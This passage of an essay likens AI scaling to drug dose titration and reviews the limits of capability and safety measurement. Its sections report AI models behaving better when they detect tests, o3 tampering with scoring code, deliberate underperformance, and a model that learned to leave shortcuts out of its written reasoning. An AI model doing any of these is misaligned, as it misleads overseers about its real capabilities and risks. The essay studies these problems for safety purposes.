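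OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from the background knowledge that everyday work requires. Naam finds that the gap is growing. If the ratio were constant, developers could correct for it, as the ISI corrects for an insensitive reagent.

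Estimates remain uncertain even when evaluators have better access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached its estimate.

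Randomised trials have also been difficult to run. METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks without it, but its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some programmers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Buclin's team had the same problem when doctors wouldn't leave patients on efavirenz unmonitored.

Even an exact measure of capability wouldn't measure danger. Smith and Haber could set a toxicity threshold for digoxin because they could study patients with digoxin poisoning. AI developers have no cases of models causing catastrophes, so they set their danger thresholds largely by argument. Lesser harms don't always rise with capability either. Among the four models that Kaplan compared, the one with the strongest pretraining scored as misbehaving least, though a more capable model can still do more damage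 when it misbehaves.

### Evaluation awareness

A patient who has skipped lithium for weeks can get a normal blood test by taking it for the few days before it. Models can produce a similarly misleading result if they detect a test and behave better during it.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one test and one example of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. METR went further in its 2026 progress report, stating that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better as a result.

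A simple formula shows what this does to a safety score. If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If its successor behaves no better in real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.25% and may think the problem has halved. Evaluation awareness is worse than an ordinary measurement error because it can grow as models become more capable.

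METR is exploring more realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether developers can make them realistic enough. Another option is to measure behaviour in real use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people oversee its agents' actions, the share of its AI research that AI performs, and how it divides its computing power. None of these figures depends on a staged test, but monitoring real use can reveal a dangerous action only after the model has attempted it.

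### Cheating on the score

A model can also distort measurements of its ability. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for it. Deliberate underperformance is more dangerous, because a developer may allow another step in scaling up when the model has already passed the limit.

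Developers can unintentionally distort the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which companies already train their models for commercial reasons.

Training can also make a useful warning sign disappear. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

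| Change during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving while it was getting worse. In a similar run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although the main run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in 2025 when they deliberately penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat.

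Developers can avoid this by leaving the reasoning out of the penalty, which is Google's policy. Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. For example, training that rewards a model for careful answers may also affect how it writes its reasoning.

### Reward over-optimisation

Titration is safest when a small increase in the dose causes a small change in the effect. In AI, researchers have studied this relationship most closely in models trained to maximise an imperfect score. As a model is optimised more strongly for that score, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

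Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. In one method, called best-of-n, a language model wrote n answers and a small scoring model picked the one it rated highest. They then checked that answer with the large model.

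They described the improvement in true quality as

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constant α reflects how useful the imperfect score is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. For best-of-n,

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The slope of R is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole improvement has gone. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 148 answers:

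| Answers to choose from | Distance, d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

This curve is smooth enough to titrate on. A developer who checked the true quality at each step would see the gains shrink and could stop near the peak. But a developer who looks only at the imperfect score gets no warning, because that score keeps rising past the peak. Checking true quality means paying people to judge the answers, and they may not be able to judge work beyond their ability.

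Later studies found the same rise and fall with other methods. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues examined methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scoring model. Quality often started to fall before the model had gone through the training data once. In 2025 Hadi Khalaf and colleagues showed that quality has a similar peak under several ways of choosing among a model's answers, and offered a method for finding that peak.

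The decline isn't always so orderly. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a score contains rare but enormous overestimates, training can raise the score without limit while barely improving true quality. A common safeguard, which penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, doesn't prevent this. Nobody knows how often real scoring systems have such errors.

### Sudden jumps in ability

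Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step improves from 90% to 98%, its chance of finishing the whole task rises from 0.5% to 36%. Scoring only the whole task therefore makes a gradual improvement look like a sudden one.

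If that argument is right, jumps are easier to predict but not necessarily less dangerous. If a cyberattack needs 50 successful steps, the danger rises with the chance of completing all 50. Developers would get an earlier warning by also measuring reliability on the individual steps, as a doctor who knows a patient's Vmax can foresee a steep rise in the phenytoin level.

The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 is a more recent example. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements in quick succession, without any sudden acceleration in the underlying research. This explanation is plausible, though gw doesn't claim it is certain. Even if it is right, two years of improvements arriving together are a large step for someone trying to keep steps small.

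Steps are hard to forecast even when the trend doesn't change. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had come out, Cotra considered that much too low.

### Harm that appears too late

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so it can produce a capability score before the next model comes out. The measurement would only just fit into the 14-day wait that Anthropic has set itself.

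Some harms take much longer to show. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of those roles, leaders will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may look sensible because it saves money or improves a service. People who have lost economic influence may also find it harder to change the rules through politics.

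This argument is about the future, and voters might notice the change and resist it. A society could also share out AI's profits or reserve important decisions for people. But people might notice the change late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as the share of economic output that AI produces, but no one knows what value would mean that people had lost too much influence.

The formula for delayed drug toxicity shows how far AI could advance before a harm appears. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and a social harm takes two years to become visible, models will by then handle tasks about a hundred times as long (2^(24/3.6)). Fialuridine's three-month delay would correspond to less than one doubling. Developers would almost have to stop if they waited for every slow harm to appear before taking another step, so they would need early signs of these harms.

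Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety work needs enough time at each stage, even if AI does most of it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, also points out that an agreement to halt is easier to design than one that approves further steps once they are safe. Countries would have trouble jointly testing a model without sharing secret methods. Doctors use dose feedback to decide when to continue, so applying it to AI would require the harder kind of agreement.

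### Steps that can't be undone

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, at least in principle, but users may object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. A hospital or business that had reorganised its work around a model would find it even harder to stop using it, and stopping could also do harm, as it can with digoxin.

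In 1970 manufacturers could recall digoxin tablets that patients hadn't taken, but a company can't withdraw an AI model once it has released the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or retrain it to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and can't delete other people's copies.

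A developer can offer a hosted version of a model first and publish the weights only after months of use. That would reveal some problems while the developer could still respond. But people would use the published model in ways the hosted version never allowed, so a clean record before publication would be only partial evidence of safety.

Better training methods are just as hard to take back, because researchers would still know them even if a government lowered its limit on computing power. Carlsmith notes that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than computing power, and that as methods improve, any computing power outside an agreement can produce more capable AI.

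### Advantages of testing software

Developers can do several things with a model that doctors can't do with a patient.

All copies of an AI model start out identical, so testers can examine the same system that the public will use. Doctors lack this advantage, because a result from one patient may not apply to the next, who could clear the drug at half the rate. The advantage shrinks once people give the copies different instructions, tools and access to different data. Copying a model also copies its faults, so a fault found in one copy will be in all of them.

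Evaluators can run the same test repeatedly. METR gives a model six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 attempts in all. This removes much of the luck, but it doesn't make up for having too few kinds of task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts add information only about the mixed third.

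Suppose a test has 14 tasks that divide in the same way, with a 50% success rate on the mixed ones. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the overall success rate is about 13 percentage points. Six attempts per task reduce it to 11, and even a million would leave it at about 11. Doubling the number of tasks, with six attempts at each, would reduce it to 8. Repetition is much more useful for detecting harms that happen once in 10,000 attempts, provided the tests include the situation that causes them.

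Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to a point before a problem appeared, change one thing and train again. This allows cleaner experiments than most of medicine can offer. A trial of lithium has to compare different people or the same person at different times, whereas developers can start two runs from the same model. Google's two runs show how useful such a comparison can be. However, restoring an earlier model doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as data being stolen, someone losing a job or someone copying a dangerous recipe.

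Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity by training a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern such as a sign that the model has recognised a test. They can suppress such patterns too, whereas a doctor can't make a patient forget that a blood test is coming. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

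This kind of check addresses evaluation awareness most directly, but it is incomplete. Suppressing a pattern may disturb other parts of the model, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. The researchers may also miss a second pattern that has the same effect. And if developers trained models to satisfy a probe, the models might learn to avoid triggering it, just as Google's model learned not to mention its shortcuts. Developers therefore have a reason to reserve some probes for testing.
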